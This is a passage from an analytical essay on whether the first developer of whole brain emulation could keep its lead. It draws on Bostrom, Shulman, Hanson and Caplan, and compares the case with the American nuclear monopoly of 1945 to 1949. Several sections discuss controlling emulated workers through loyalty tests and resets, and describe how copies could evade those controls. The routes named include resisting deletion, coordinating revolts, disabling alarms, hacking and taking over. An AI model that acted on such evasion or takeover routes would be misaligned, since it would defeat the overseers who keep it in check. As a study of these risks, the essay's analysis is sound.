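At present a follower could learn a great deal from published research. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the field's researchers are spread across decentralised academic laboratories, and academics publish their methods. If a leader emerged from this community, its rivals would already know most of what it knew, apart from the last few steps. Researchers would probably publish less as success came closer and governments took an interest.

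Spies and former partners could supply some of what remained secret. Shulman and Armstrong note that the Soviet bomb of 1949 owed much to espionage, and that the British bomb of 1952 followed Britain's formal participation in the American project. Human employees can also take bribes, or resign and join a competitor. Bostrom points out that an AI made of perfectly loyal parts would not have this problem. Emulated workers would fall between the two, because they could be as resentful as human employees but would need help to smuggle out a copy of themselves.

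Bostrom observes that a demonstration alone can encourage others to develop an invention independently. This could matter more for emulation than it did for satellites, because one convincing success would show every rival that a brain can be emulated. Investors and governments could then spend much larger sums with more confidence.

Participants in the 2008 debate disagreed about whether the money would be enough. The economist James Miller argued that a rival with good long-term prospects could raise as much as it needed on capital markets, even if the leader currently made better use of each dollar. Shulman answered that this works only if lenders expect repayment and the borrower can approach them without the government stepping in. He also noted that if a borrower's project succeeded completely, no court could force it to repay. Even with the money, a rival would need months or years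 to obtain microscopes and trained staff.

Stealing a finished emulation could be much faster. After spies obtained the American bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium. Someone who stole an emulation would need only the program that runs it and enough computers. The roadmap estimates that one mind emulated at level 4 takes up 8,000 terabytes. That would fill about 270 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which a small van could carry, or take 74 days to send over a connection of ten gigabits a second. At Hanson's figure of 125 terabytes, a mind would fit on five drives or take 28 hours to send.

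The thief would also get everything the emulated person knew. If the leader had scanned one of its own engineers, a stolen copy could explain how the rest of the project worked, provided she agreed to help. L in the formula would then be only the time between the leader's start and the rival's first use of the stolen copy, even if the rival's own research was ten years behind.

In the discussion below Grace's summary, one reader asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another replied that the code might suit only the leader's hardware, and that a rival could take a while to accept that its own approach had lost. Those delays would probably last months at most. Legal protection would not add much. In a passage Hanson quotes in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Shulman suggests that patents and copyright could help developers prevent unlicensed copying, but with great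 practical and ethical difficulties. A hostile state could also ignore those laws.

### What would lengthen it

The need for equipment would slow any rival that had to do the work itself. Bostrom thinks the first emulation could require hundreds of fast scanning machines. Schons cites a 2023 report in which the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would require 20 electron microscopes running continuously for about five years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years, and a human brain is far larger.

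But these costs are falling quickly. Schons now thinks a complete map of a mouse brain could be made in about five years for $100 million, because of expansion microscopy, coloured protein labels that distinguish neighbouring neurons, and software that proofreads the tracings. If his estimate is right, the price has fallen at least seventyfold since 2023. A follower that started a few years after the leader might therefore spend much less and work much faster. Someone who stole a finished copy wouldn't need the scanning equipment at all.

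A leader could try to keep its success secret. Bostrom thinks this is feasible if the transition takes months or years, for example inside a covert state programme. But he expects projects that need a lot of physical capital to be easier to monitor, and hundreds of microscopes and a data centre are harder to hide than a small software team. The leader might also sabotage its rivals' laboratories.

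Reinvestment might let a lead grow by itself. Shulman argued in the 2008 debate that the only party with a cheap emulation design would get a far higher return on research spending than anyone else. It could rent computers and run emulations of expert researchers on them, while its rivals had to hire people. Hanson replied that wealth does not necessarily make its owner better at finding new ways to get rich, and that anyone with money can invest in research. Shulman answered that this particular wealth would consist of highly intelligent researchers, engineers and managers. He seems right about the first few months, when a rival could not buy anything equivalent. How long the advantage lasted would depend on how quickly the design spread.

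*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models this contest for artificial general intelligence. It tracks the gaps between two economies in technology, how widely they use it, hardware and sometimes capital. Using the technology generates experience that improves it, and the income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower copies what it can.

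A simplified version with a single gap shows why the outcome can go either way. Let G be the logarithm of the leader's size divided by the follower's. If reinvestment widens the gap at a rate r and copying narrows it at a rate s, then

dG/dt = (r − s)G

With r at 6 percent a month and s at 10 percent, the gap halves about every 17 months, and if the rates are swapped, it doubles in the same time. Small changes in either rate can therefore determine whether a lead disappears or becomes permanent.

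Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found both permanent and temporary leads. A lead could become permanent even when the technology did not improve itself, because the leader could use income from wider use to shut the follower out. A follower that acted while the gap was small did far better than one that waited. The model assumes that machines can fully replace human labour and that they work reliably. The first assumption fits emulations better than most software, but nobody has measured either rate for emulation, so the model cannot predict which outcome is more likely.

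A follower might also copy the leader's ideas more slowly as the gap grew. Bostrom compares a follower to a cyclist who drops so far behind that the riders ahead no longer shelter him from the wind. If the leader had moved to specialised chips and heavily modified emulations, a rival still struggling with its first brain scan might be unable to use the leader's latest ideas even if it obtained them.

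### Would emulation arrive gradually or suddenly?

The size of a lead depends partly on whether rivals are already working on emulation when the leader succeeds. Bostrom thinks a human emulation is more likely than an AI breakthrough to come after a "clear gradient of steady advances". An insect emulation would allow a decent guess at how hard the remaining work is, and a mouse emulation would allow a much more precise one. Governments would then have time to start their own projects. But the claimed fly uploads of 2026 suggest that such milestones may be hard to recognise, since a company can announce one without having reached it.

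*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, another online discussion of Bostrom's book, notes his point that the amount of warning depends on the order in which scanning, computing and modelling mature. If computing matures last, the first emulation will be slow and expensive. Miller's *Billion Dollar Bots* describes that case. A group with $300 million rents about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours, mainly for the prestige, and runs a mind at perhaps a tenth of human speed. The project earns nothing, but everyone can see that falling prices will soon make emulations profitable. Miller expected governments to respond by spending trillions of dollars. The first group might then have no lead by the time emulations became profitable.

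If modelling comes last, which looks more likely at present, there could be much less warning. Laboratories might already have detailed scans of human brains and enough computing power to run many emulations. Whoever then learned to infer how neurons behave from how they look could go from failed simulations to thousands of useful workers within months.

Grace disagrees with Bostrom's expectation of a slower transition, writing in *Superintelligence 27* that there is "an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress" with emulation. Her reason is probably that a nearly finished emulation is worth very little. A translation program that gets nine sentences out of ten right can still be useful, but a brain model with a tenth of its connections wrong might produce only seizures or noise. Each improvement in scanning would then bring in almost no income until one brought in a great deal.

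Grace and Bostrom could both be right, since Bostrom is describing progress in the laboratory and Grace may be describing the value of the result. Steady scientific progress would keep the lead short by giving rivals time to prepare, but a sudden jump in value would make each month of it worth more. A leader would benefit most if its rivals saw the earlier milestones but refused to spend money on something that did not yet work.

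Hanson expects rapid growth but doubts that one project would pull far ahead of the world economy. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he considers a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. In that case, the world economy would begin to double every year within three years of a noticeable change, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. On those figures, a four-month lead during the first three years would give the leader an advantage of at most about 26 percent, because doubling would still take at least a year. The advantage would reach 16-fold only if the leader kept the four-month lead until growth was at its fastest.

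Hanson's main reason for thinking that one party couldn't stay ahead is that its advances would leak. He argued in 2008 that chimpanzees could not acquire the useful changes in human ancestors' brains because genes rarely pass between species. But human inventions spread by imitation and communication, which has limited how much any group gains by being first. He asked what would stop future inventions from spreading the same way. For emulation, the most likely barrier is the leader's ability to guard its files and the software that runs them. A few months of good security could be enough if output doubled every week or two, but if it doubled every 18 months, Hanson's more cautious figure, the leader would have to keep them safe for decades.

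## What could one party do with a workforce of copies, and would they obey?

A leader that kept its files safe would still depend on the cooperation of the emulated people in them. An emulated engineer has the memories, friendships and grievances of the woman whose brain the leader scanned, and would usually rather go on living than stop existing when her task is done. If one copy comes to hate her employer, thousands of others may too. All sides of the debate over whether copies would obey argue from human history and thought experiments.

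### A recipe for loyalty

Shulman described in 2010 how a leader might make copies more reliable than any human staff. The leader would scan someone who already shared its aims, start many copies, and watch how they behaved in staged situations, such as a bribe or an apparent chance to escape. No copy would remember the earlier tests, so the leader could try a thousand versions of the bribe on copies that each thought theirs was the first.

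Once the leader found a state in which an emulation behaved reliably, it would save that state and run short-lived copies from it. It might do the same to raise productivity, but here it would replace the copies often to stop experience from changing their loyalties. A human police officer who spends ten years listening to dissidents may begin to agree with them, but a copy with one day's memory of the work probably won't. Copies who accept being replaced for the sake of the group's aims make up Shulman's superorganism.

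Passing the tests would be good evidence of loyalty, though not proof. If copies went through 1,000 different situations typical of the work without a betrayal, then by a standard statistical rule the leader could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of betrayal was below 0.3 percent. In a workforce that carried out a million tasks a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 betrayals a day. Repeating one test on more copies would add little evidence, since identical people in identical situations mostly do the same thing.

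An emulation also sees and hears only what the leader's computers send her, so she could rarely be sure that a chance to rebel was real. That would discourage rebellion but make loyalty tests harder to interpret, because a copy might behave well only out of suspicion. Shulman also suggested observing the emulation's software directly. This would help if someone knew how to recognize disloyalty in a brain, but a leader could build an emulation without knowing that.

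### Why would anyone accept deletion?

The leader controls the hardware and could delete copies without asking them. But a copy who dreads being deleted at the end of her shift has a reason to cheat or escape, so this method works best with copies of people who don't mind being deleted.

Some people might not mind because of what they believe about survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters is psychological continuity, meaning that overlapping chains of memory, intention and character link the present person to someone in the future. In his view, a traveller loses nothing important if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, while slightly fewer thought she dies.

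A deleted worker is worse off than the traveller, because the traveller's copy carries on from where she stopped. If the leader deletes a worker at five o'clock and replaces her from that morning's file, the replacement remembers nothing of the day. Shulman acknowledges the difference, but thinks that people who care mainly about psychological similarity might regard being deleted and replaced as no worse than forgetting a night out.

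Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her commitments. Even a selfish person would have some reason to encourage this attitude before the leader copied her, because if she cares equally about the two people she is about to become, she will want them to care about each other.

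These beliefs are probably easier to hold for someone thinking about a future copy than for a copy that has ten minutes left. Many people who agree with Parfit in a seminar might panic in that position. But the leader could test for this, and would need to find only one person who stayed calm.

### A police force with one mind

Shulman thought a leader could copy such a person billions of times to staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", with as many inspectors as residents. Early leaders could not come close to this, because it would take too much power. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million people, or roughly one for every 180. A mind that needs 125 terabytes of memory would fill about 430 of the 2026 chips described earlier, and running 91,000 such minds would take about 79 gigawatts, more than eighty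 times the power of Colossus 2. One inspector for each of the 16 million people would take about 14,000 gigawatts, roughly four times the world's average electricity consumption.

Running each inspector faster would reduce the number needed, since each could review many people's records in turn. Much of surveillance is also sorting recordings, which ordinary software can do. Still, complete surveillance by emulations would have to wait until computers were perhaps a thousand times more efficient or the leader's economy had grown enormously.

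Even a much smaller force of copies could weaken an old check on rulers, the risk that subordinates may refuse orders. In August 1991 a Soviet commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. If a ruler needs a hundred officers to carry out a massacre and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If all hundred are copies of one person in the same mental state, they will tend to decide alike, and the chance that all obey is close to 95 percent. The ruler could also try the order on test copies first and choose a different officer to copy if they refused.

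In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman warn that despots with this kind of technology could become harder to overthrow and would have less need to accommodate other powerful people or the public. Elections might offer little protection, because a party able to mass-produce minds that support any cause could outvote everyone else if those minds had votes. Shulman pointed out in 2010 that the same police force could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny. The tyranny could be permanent because the guards' loyalty would not fade over time.

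Both outcomes depend on who controls the saved file. If a leader restores a police officer every morning from a file saved ten years ago, the officer knows nothing about those ten years except what her briefing contains. If it says that the president has cancelled the election because of a foreign plot, she has no memories that would give her reason to doubt it. An official who could rewrite the briefings, or replace the file with one of a person loyal to himself, could quickly take over the police. Copies enforcing a constitution would need a way to check what they are told, but the more freedom they have to investigate, the more their opinions can change.

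### Hanson's objections

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson disputes that shared values are as easy to achieve or as useful as this account requires. He argues that values in nature and in human organisations tend to be closely aligned on a small scale and much less so on a large one. For example, the parts of a brain are better aligned than the members of a species, and a team is better aligned than a nation. If sharing values across a whole society were easy and useful, successful societies ought to do more of it.

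Hanson's explanation is that values are mixed up with everything else a mind knows. A copy who spends a year selling medical equipment learns to notice different things and care about different people from a copy who designs it. The leader can prevent this by resetting both every evening, but then neither learns the job. The leader also couldn't easily merge the two afterwards into one mind with both sets of skills. It could train a single template in every task, but a generalist is usually worse at each job than a specialist.

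Hanson also thinks that evolution and culture have already made people about as loyal to their teams as is useful, so a mind altered to be much more loyal would probably lose something else, such as mental agility. Most of the gains that Shulman describes could come from property rights, contracts and trade. A person could agree before copying that each copy will receive certain resources and will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. Accepting such terms takes much less devotion than belonging to a superorganism. Hanson therefore expects emulations to form somewhat larger groups than people do now, but nothing close to one group spanning the world.

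Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that one lineage would run the whole economy, but less reason to doubt that one could run a police force. When many firms compete, a firm that sacrifices too much skill for loyalty loses customers. A sole leader has no such competitors while its lead lasts, so it could accept less inventive workers in exchange for safety. The objection about learning is also weaker for guards and censors than for engineers, because a dictator may be content with guards who never have new ideas. Contracts would not restrain a leader that controlled the courts.

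### Would the leader simply choose obedient people?

Reviewing Hanson's *The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that employers could get obedient emulations by choosing obedient people to copy, without any elaborate theory of identity. The book describes emulations as recognisably human, with human friendships and disputes, but it also says that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of people. Caplan asked why they would not pick the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint.

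In a later post, Caplan (2016) argues that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would decide whom to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and self-interest would lead many owners to choose slavery. Employers normally struggle to know how hard a worker could work, but an owner of emulations could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, record what they achieved, and threaten all the other copies with pain if they did less. Competition would keep anyone from treating them better later. In *Robin's Turing Test* he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them. Caplan does not believe emulations would be conscious, so he regards this as an excellent outcome for humans.

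Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* reviews the economics of slavery. Complete control and threats of pain worked best for simple jobs that owners could easily watch, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. For complicated jobs, owners usually allowed slaves more discretion and some income of their own, because a resentful craftsman can do a lot of damage. Most emulations would have complicated jobs, so Hanson expects arrangements closer to debt or ordinary employment. He also notes that psychologists class docility as part of a passive temperament, which is most closely associated with neuroticism, and that neurotic people tend to be less productive.

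Hanson also cited the rarity of slavery as evidence, writing that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that parts of this history were wrong. The figure for the South is wrong, since about a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved in 1860.

The two economists also disagreed about whether fear motivates people to do skilled work. Caplan pointed out that Stalin's nuclear scientists expected execution if they failed, and they produced a bomb. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that employers would copy people like the few hundred most productive in the world, and that threats of pain are not what motivates them. The Soviet case doesn't settle the matter, because the scientists also received prizes, cars and country houses, and many believed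 their country needed the weapon.

Early scans would destroy the brain, so Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. A talented engineer at the height of her career is unlikely to volunteer for death followed by slavery. The leader's first recruits would therefore have real bargaining power, but they would lose most of it once they were scanned, because the leader would then control their surroundings. A ruthless state could also scan prisoners. Someone who had paid a company to preserve her brain after death might have consented to emulation decades earlier, without knowing who would run her.

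Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector. A leader therefore doesn't need docile geniuses to be common. Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em* quotes Caplan's complaint that everything depends on which people get emulated and that no standard theory predicts who they will be. Caplan is probably right in the case of a single leader, because one committee might choose whom to emulate, and it could choose badly.

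### Could the copies revolt?

Caplan's two ways of securing obedience fit poorly with Shulman's. Threatening a copy with deletion won't work if her owner chose her because she doesn't mind being deleted. If he threatens her with pain instead, he gives her a new motive to rebel.

Copies of one person would make unusually good conspirators. Human plotters take a risk each time they recruit someone, but a copy would already know roughly what the others want and how they would react. The copies might even coordinate without communicating, since each could predict what the rest would probably do. The party controlling them could also exploit this similarity. To learn how they might revolt, it could start another copy, tell her that the revolt had already succeeded, and ask how she did it.

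Hourly deletion would make plotting difficult, although copies who all had the same thought might leave notes for their successors. Emulations with long memories would be more dangerous. Managers, scientists and the programmers who maintain the emulation software all need months or years of experience, and the programmers would know how to turn off the alarms. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon mentions that copies of a single person might take over by economic means or by hacking.

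Outsiders could also start a revolt. Bostrom and Shulman point out that anyone with an exact copy of a mind can experiment on it until they find a psychological weakness, then exploit that weakness in every other copy. A rival that stole a copy of the leader's police officer could try ten thousand lies on her in private and broadcast the one that worked. If the leader staffed its forces from several lineages, they would be harder to turn all at once, but the leader would bring back some of the disagreement it had tried to remove.

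When emulations run fast, a small risk of revolt per generation can become a large risk per calendar year. Caplan noted that emulations in Hanson's book live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance in a single human year would be about 40 percent. That corresponds to roughly 100 generations, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 0.39. Emulations running at 100 times human speed would live through only about four 25-year generations in that year, so the chance would be about 2 percent. However, the 0.5 percent is an invented number, and a workforce that the leader keeps restoring from one file has no generations in the usual sense.

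Caplan does not expect this to happen, because he thinks owners would select emulations for docility. Hanson offers only a "reasonable hope" that emulations would leave human property alone, because both groups would rely on the same laws and financial system. Caplan (2016) reported after a public debate that Hanson saw a 30 percent chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30 percent. Neither was describing a leader's first few hundred emulations, which would depend on humans for electricity and repairs. Their best chance of a takeover would come later, once the leader had put emulations in charge of its weapons, factories and security.

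### A leader who is scanned

A ruler or chief executive could use copies of himself, who would know his plans, in place of the generals, spies and managers he would otherwise have to trust. Whether the copies would obey him depends on what he wants. Bostrom and Shulman observe that copying produces a population with identical motives if the original's goals are "non-indexical", meaning that they don't refer to the person who holds them. Copies of a man who wants his country to be rich will all want the same thing and can work together, but copies of a man who wants to be president will each want an office that only one of them can hold. People who fight their way to the top of a government often want power for themselves, so their copies may make poor subordinates.

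Destructive scanning makes this worse, since it leaves no living original with a better claim to rule than the copies. The ruler would have to settle the succession beforehand and hope that his copies respected the arrangement. An old or dying ruler might take that risk. If one copy secured power, he would not age, and the regime would no longer end with the dictator's death.

A leader who employs emulations but stays human himself remains alive but has trouble keeping up with them. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey imagined a human owner who checks on his workers once a day. Ordinary emulations would experience three or four years between inspections, which he compared to the longest sea voyages of past centuries, and the fastest managers would experience something more like millennia. He doubted that a company under close human control could compete with one whose managers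 had more freedom. The owner could slow his workers down, and if he had no rivals, he wouldn't risk losing his lead. But if a rival were a few months behind, he would be tempted to let them run at full speed and trust the emulated managers, who would then make most of the decisions.

### Whom to scan first

Shulman thought humanity might do best to try to make early emulations benevolent through careful selection, testing and cultivation. The most detailed proposal comes from *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018), which looks at how institutions chose astronauts, judges and the first donors to the Human Genome Project.

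Feygin and colleagues would advertise worldwide for volunteers aged 21 to 65. They would use a first application to screen out people with brain injuries or other obvious grounds for exclusion, then run a long set of tests of personality, values and intelligence. The finalists would live with each other and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so that the researchers could observe their behaviour and the candidates had time to withdraw. Feygin and colleagues want someone compassionate and content, who cares about the welfare of all people and has little interest in power. They would exclude violent criminals and people with certain psychiatric diagnoses, including bipolar disorder and schizophrenia.

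Feygin and colleagues would also bar project staff and their families from becoming the first emulation, partly because staff might feel pressure to volunteer. The rule would also exclude the project's head. The Human Genome Project had a similar rule for laboratory staff. But Feygin and colleagues want the first person to be experienced in AI research, and would prefer to scan a whole team of AI safety researchers at once in case one copy behaves badly. In a field with fewer than 500 specialists, it could be difficult to find people who understand the risks and have no connection with the project.

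Some of the desired traits would also suit a tyrant. Feygin and colleagues look for a passive character with an aversion to conflict, much like the docile worker in Caplan's account. Such a person might be less likely to seize power, but also less likely to refuse an order from someone who had seized it. A candidate who would disobey a criminal order is safer for the public but more troublesome for the leader, who makes the selection. A company in a race would probably look first for technical skill, and a security service for loyalty.

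Whoever the leader chose to copy, the agreement that person signed might not bind her copies. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation that stops believing in the project must still fulfil a contract it never signed, and whether the researchers may terminate it for refusing. The copy would remember signing, but might reasonably say she had not known what she was agreeing to. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that consent is enough, because one unusually compliant person could agree to be copied into an enormous exploited underclass.

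### Would emulations keep human values?

Many people find emulation less frightening than other forms of artificial intelligence because its motives would be familiar. Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" that have our values, but she showed a picture of marching soldiers when she mentioned the drawbacks. A leader who copies someone faithfully gets that person's values, including any cruelty, in circumstances that no human has experienced. Someone who was kind among friends and neighbours may not remain so after a subjective century of work among thousands of copies of herself.

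An imperfect copy might lack even those values. A leader in a hurry would first check the skills it needs, such as whether its emulated engineer could still design chips. Damage to her sympathy or self-control could be harder to detect, particularly if she spent all her time on technical problems. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes using functional tests to help determine which imperfections matter. A leader would need tests of moral behaviour as well as skill, and the engineer's family and friends might be better judges of her moral behaviour than her employer.

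Deliberately editing copies is also risky. Experiments that might make them more productive could change what they care about, and Salamon warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once people start editing them. Shulman expected competition to encourage such editing, because if a small gain in output let one group of emulations displace the others, the rest would have to accept changes that risked madness or altered values. Over time, this could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would consider worthless. A leader with no competitors could reject such changes without being displaced, at least until a follower came close to catching up.

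Bostrom and Shulman suggest one safeguard that only digital minds could use. Before a change becomes permanent, an earlier saved copy of the same person examines the altered version and approves or vetoes the change. That copy would know better than anyone what the person cared about before the change. But the leader would have to honour a veto, and it has little reason to do so if the change makes its workers more obedient.

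## Is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 a good comparison?

No one has ever had sole control of emulation, so writers who ask how such a leader would behave look for a government that once monopolised another powerful technology. The usual example is the United States, which tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and had no nuclear rival until the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949. Bostrom uses this period in *Superintelligence* to ask whether a party with a decisive strategic advantage would take over the world.

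The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than four weeks after its first test, while it was at war with Japan. For the next four years it attacked nobody with the bomb and did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. This is some reassurance about the first party to control emulation if American leaders could have dominated the world and chose not to, but much weaker evidence if they lacked the means.

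### How strong was the monopoly?

The American arsenal was tiny for most of the period. The table compares the official figures, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, with the higher figures for the same years in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs (official) | Explosive power (megatons) | Built that year | Bombs (Gartner) |
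|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 123 | 235 |

The two series may differ partly because they count at different times of year. *Espionage During the Manhattan Project*, a chapter from a history of the weapons programme, dates the official count of nine bombs to June 1946. If the other official counts are also from mid-year and Gartner's are from the end of the year, the United States had roughly 200 bombs when its monopoly ended. It had 31,255 in 1967, according to *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010), a Pentagon fact sheet.

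Using even a few bombs would have been slow. In early 1947 the stockpile consisted of unassembled parts. A bomb of the design dropped on Nagasaki weighed about 10,000 pounds, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. A B-29 bomber could carry only one (Norris, 2013, *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*), and in mid-1948 the air force had about thirty suitably modified B-29s. These planes could not reach most Soviet targets from American soil and return, so they would have needed bases abroad.

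Hardly anyone knew all this. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Secrecy may have helped the government by hiding its weakness from Moscow, but it also hid that weakness from most of the politicians and officers who argued about using the monopoly.

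*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how American war planners treated the atomic bomb as a better way of doing what bombers had done to Germany and Japan. The first plan, Pincher (1946), called for aircraft based in Britain, Egypt and India to bomb Soviet industry while the navy blockaded the coast and the army prepared an invasion. The planners hoped that a quick atomic offensive would make the invasion unnecessary. The later plans Broiler and Crankshaft kept the same targets but assumed smaller forces.

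In 1949 a military committee studied the likely effects of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. Its findings, known as the Harmon Report, were that the bombs would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not break the population's will to fight and might strengthen it. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the war against Germany and had kept fighting. Soviet armies could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe, where the Western allies had 12 divisions in 1950 against an estimated 175 Soviet divisions.

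### Could the United States have imposed its will?

Members of the online reading group on Bostrom's book, run by Katja Grace, disagreed about whether the United States could have used its monopoly to dominate the world. One thought that it could have attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs, replaced them quickly, and taken control while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities might only have provoked Stalin into seizing the rest of Europe. A third said that domination would have been very hard to keep.

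The production figures weaken the first commenter's argument. The United States added seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947, so it could not have replaced its arsenal quickly. Its whole arsenal in 1947 had the explosive power of 260,000 tons of TNT. The Allies had dropped well over a million tons of bombs on Germany, which fought on until their armies occupied it. The comparison is rough, since an atomic bomb does its damage in one place and without warning, but it suggests that 13 atomic bombs would not have defeated a much larger country.

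Bostrom himself claims only that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one by expanding its arsenal as fast as it could. This is easier to defend, because American factories were making more than 120 bombs a year by 1949, and an earlier effort might have produced several hundred by then. However, the air force would have had to find Soviet nuclear plants that American intelligence mostly could not locate, and someone would have had to police the Soviet Union afterwards. The United States probably never had a decisive strategic advantage in these years, although it could have killed millions of people trying to gain one.

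### Threats and preventive war

Some American leaders at first expected the bomb to win diplomatic concessions without being used. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, the historian Gar Alperovitz overstated the case that Truman bombed Japan to intimidate the Soviet Union, but Truman did expect a great geopolitical advantage from the monopoly. Stalin took the bombing as a move against his country and became more hostile. When the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the American bomb and conceded nothing important.

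Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had come to think such pressure would fail. In *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), he warned that keeping the technology secret and using it to dictate Soviet policy might lead to "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". He also argued that nuclear knowledge was knowledge of nature, which no government could hide for long. He wanted to approach Moscow directly about sharing control, but he retired that month and Truman did not take up his proposal.

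Others wanted a more explicit threat. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's nuclear plants before they became a threat.

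The idea also reached the president through official channels. Gentile describes how a board of scientists and officers, set up to evaluate the 1946 bomb tests at Bikini, reported at the end of 1947 that attack would be the only generally effective defence against atomic weapons. The board wanted a new legal definition of aggression that would let American forces strike first at an enemy preparing to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that Truman should consider this and marked the relevant paragraphs for him. Truman did not change the policy, and wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

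Preventive war was also hard to reconcile with the ideal that America never strikes first. Its supporters often avoided the term, and some described an attack on Soviet bomber factories as defence. Bernard Brodie, a leading nuclear strategist, later said preventive war was a live issue before 1950, but only among a small and earnest minority.

The most public calls for preventive war came after the monopoly had ended. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive attack in an interview soon afterwards, and the air force removed him from his post. A few months earlier, the National Security Council's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950) had listed war as the third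 of four possible courses and advised against it. The timing of these calls casts doubt on the expectation that a leader will stay calm. The United States could wait safely while the Soviet Union had no bomb, but waiting seemed more dangerous once its rival had begun to catch up.

The Berlin blockade was the hardest test of what the monopoly could achieve short of war. Soviet forces cut the land routes to West Berlin on 24 June 1948, when the United States had perhaps fifty to a hundred bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, though none of those aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. Fear of the bomb had not stopped him from starting the crisis, though it may be why he never shot down the transport planes.

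### The offer to share control

Bostrom also describes a gentler way the United States could have used its monopoly to create a singleton. It could have offered to give up its bombs in return for a strong world authority that prevented anyone else from building them. The Truman administration tried a version of this in 1946.

The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a large government power company. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb's design, wrote most of the report. The two groups proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium and thorium mines, oversee nuclear research and production, and license peaceful uses (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). It would also do its own advanced research, because inspectors who only enforced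 rules would soon know too little to recognise a threat.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations. Baruch accepted most of it but added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He also made clear that the United States would dispose of its bombs only after the control system was working. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb first and discuss enforcement afterwards. Neither side changed its position over the next six months. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

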